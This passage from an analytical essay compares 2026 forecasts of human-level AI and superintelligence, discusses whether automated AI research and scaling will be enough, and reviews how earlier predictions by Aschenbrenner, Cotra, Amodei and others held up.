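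Forecasts that extrapolate only chips and budgets would miss this change completely, and forecasts that assume a steady rate of algorithmic improvement would miss most of it. If the new pace lasts, both kinds give dates that are too late. In the two-scenario example, doubling the pace moves the first scenario from the end of 2029 to the middle of 2028. But METR is unsure whether the pace will last. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

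A faster rise in the index also doesn't show that AI is getting closer to a missing idea. If human-level AI requires learning on the job or judging research proposals, models could improve twice as fast at checkable tasks and still lack these abilities. The speed-up affects the second scenario mainly by making it easier to look for the idea.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

| Forecaster | When (2026) | Forecast |
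|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | February | 90% chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | mid-year | About 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | November | AI that matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
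| Ege Erdil, researcher at Google DeepMind | November | About 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | November | More than 50% chance of the same explosion before 2029 |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down |

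(thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, gives Amodei's figure, and thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's. Transformer quotes Hassabis. Erdil and Kokotajlo's figures come from Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.)

These forecasts concern different events, so their dates are not directly comparable. Hassabis gives no date here, but his figure is the most direct estimate of whether scaling is enough. It corresponds to the middle row of the example. Even in the other half of cases, he expects existing techniques to need "some innovation", so he isn't predicting that larger versions of today's models will be enough.

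Patel's forecast changed the most. In 2025 he gave a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast, and earlier in 2026 he would still have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He had long argued that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. He repeats that point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), which came out after he changed his mind. He now thinks that AI can automate AI research without those abilities, and that automated research will then quickly produce them.

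Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues mainly from AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI is automating proof but has shown little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel replies that this limitation matters less in AI research, because companies want methods that measurably improve training and don't much care about theory. He also cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If other simple ideas similarly remain undiscovered, a system that keeps combining known ideas might find them.

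Pachocki makes a similar comparison with mathematics in OpenAI's essay, writing that "as soon as 2027 we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining. He expects new transformative abilities once OpenAI's pretraining loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months at the rate METR fitted to OpenAI's figures since February 2026, but would take more than three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki gives no probability for the avalanche and no date for human-level AI, so his essay is a warning rather than a full forecast.

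His account of 2026 also differs from METR's, because he attributes only a small part of OpenAI's steep fall in loss to automation. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different companies and METR measured abilities instead of loss. But if OpenAI's progress sped up mostly for reasons other than automation, a speed-up at another company is weaker evidence that AI has begun to improve itself.

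Mathematics may be a misleading guide, because testing a new pretraining method is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof. The agents in Epoch AI's research test already faced this difficulty. As METR understands it, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life". Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, says that the length of tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, according to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

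Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about this feedback loop. Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate AI research soon, probably in 2027, and thinks that weaknesses such as needing too much data will then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil doubts that better AI could keep speeding up research for long with a fixed supply of chips and data. If both of Erdil's figures referred to the same event, they would imply a 20% chance of a rapid explosion before 2029, followed by about a 4% chance each year until 2040. The long wait could reflect a missing idea, but it could equally reflect a shortage of computing power or real-world experience, so readers can't tell from a late date alone whether a forecaster thinks scaling is enough.

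### How the older predictions turned out

Critics who said that networks needed better inference were right that it was important. An analysis by Epoch AI compared models with and without reasoning on four measures of ability. On three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast, while the fourth showed no acceleration. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the recent improvements had come largely without larger training runs.

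But most of these critics were wrong about how inference would improve. In 2017, Constantin had expected a conceptual breakthrough, and Bengio and Hu had proposed a world model separate from the inference machine. Instead, companies gave the same kind of pretrained network more training. OpenAI released o1, which was trained this way, a little over four years after GPT-3.

If we count this training as the missing idea, the sceptics were right and the wait was short. But it is risky to assume that the next wait will be as short. We can measure the wait only for ideas that people have already found, and these tend to be the easier ones. Reinforcement learning was also decades old, so researchers had to make a known method work on language models rather than invent one.

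Supporters of scaling did better at predicting what networks could learn, but those who expected larger pretraining runs to be enough were wrong about 2024 and 2025. Amodei's prediction has held up better because it was broader. His 2017 list of what matters includes computation, data, the length of training and an objective that scales, so it allows for reinforcement learning. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says that progress has been within a year or two of what he expected. However, a hypothesis that allows any scalable objective is hard to refute, and no one in 2020 could have concluded from it that they should build reasoning models.

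Aschenbrenner's forecast, made three months before o1 appeared, came closest to what happened. But he was much too optimistic about how much work AI could do per token. He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so a million tokens would correspond to a month of work. In the AI Security Institute's 2026 tests, agents needed millions of tokens for tasks that take a human expert an hour. That is more than a hundred times as many as he assumed, although tokens have also become cheaper.

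It is too early to judge Cotra's median date. The report's lowest estimate was too low, since companies have trained models with more than 10²⁴ operations and no model has yet transformed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The higher estimates may prove far too high. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations, many powers of ten below the middle of Cotra's range, and some forecasters think their successors will soon automate AI research.

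Predictions about the pace of progress have been the least accurate. Sutskever and Ord thought that progress in pretraining was ending or had stalled, but loss fell steeply in 2026. The AI Futures Project also underestimated progress. In its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI automates its own development in 2027. That December, the group moved automated coding into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Eleven months later, it returned to earlier dates. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi reports that Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027, mostly because of METR's report, and that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as they did. The new dates are based on a pace that Anthropic has kept up for about a year.
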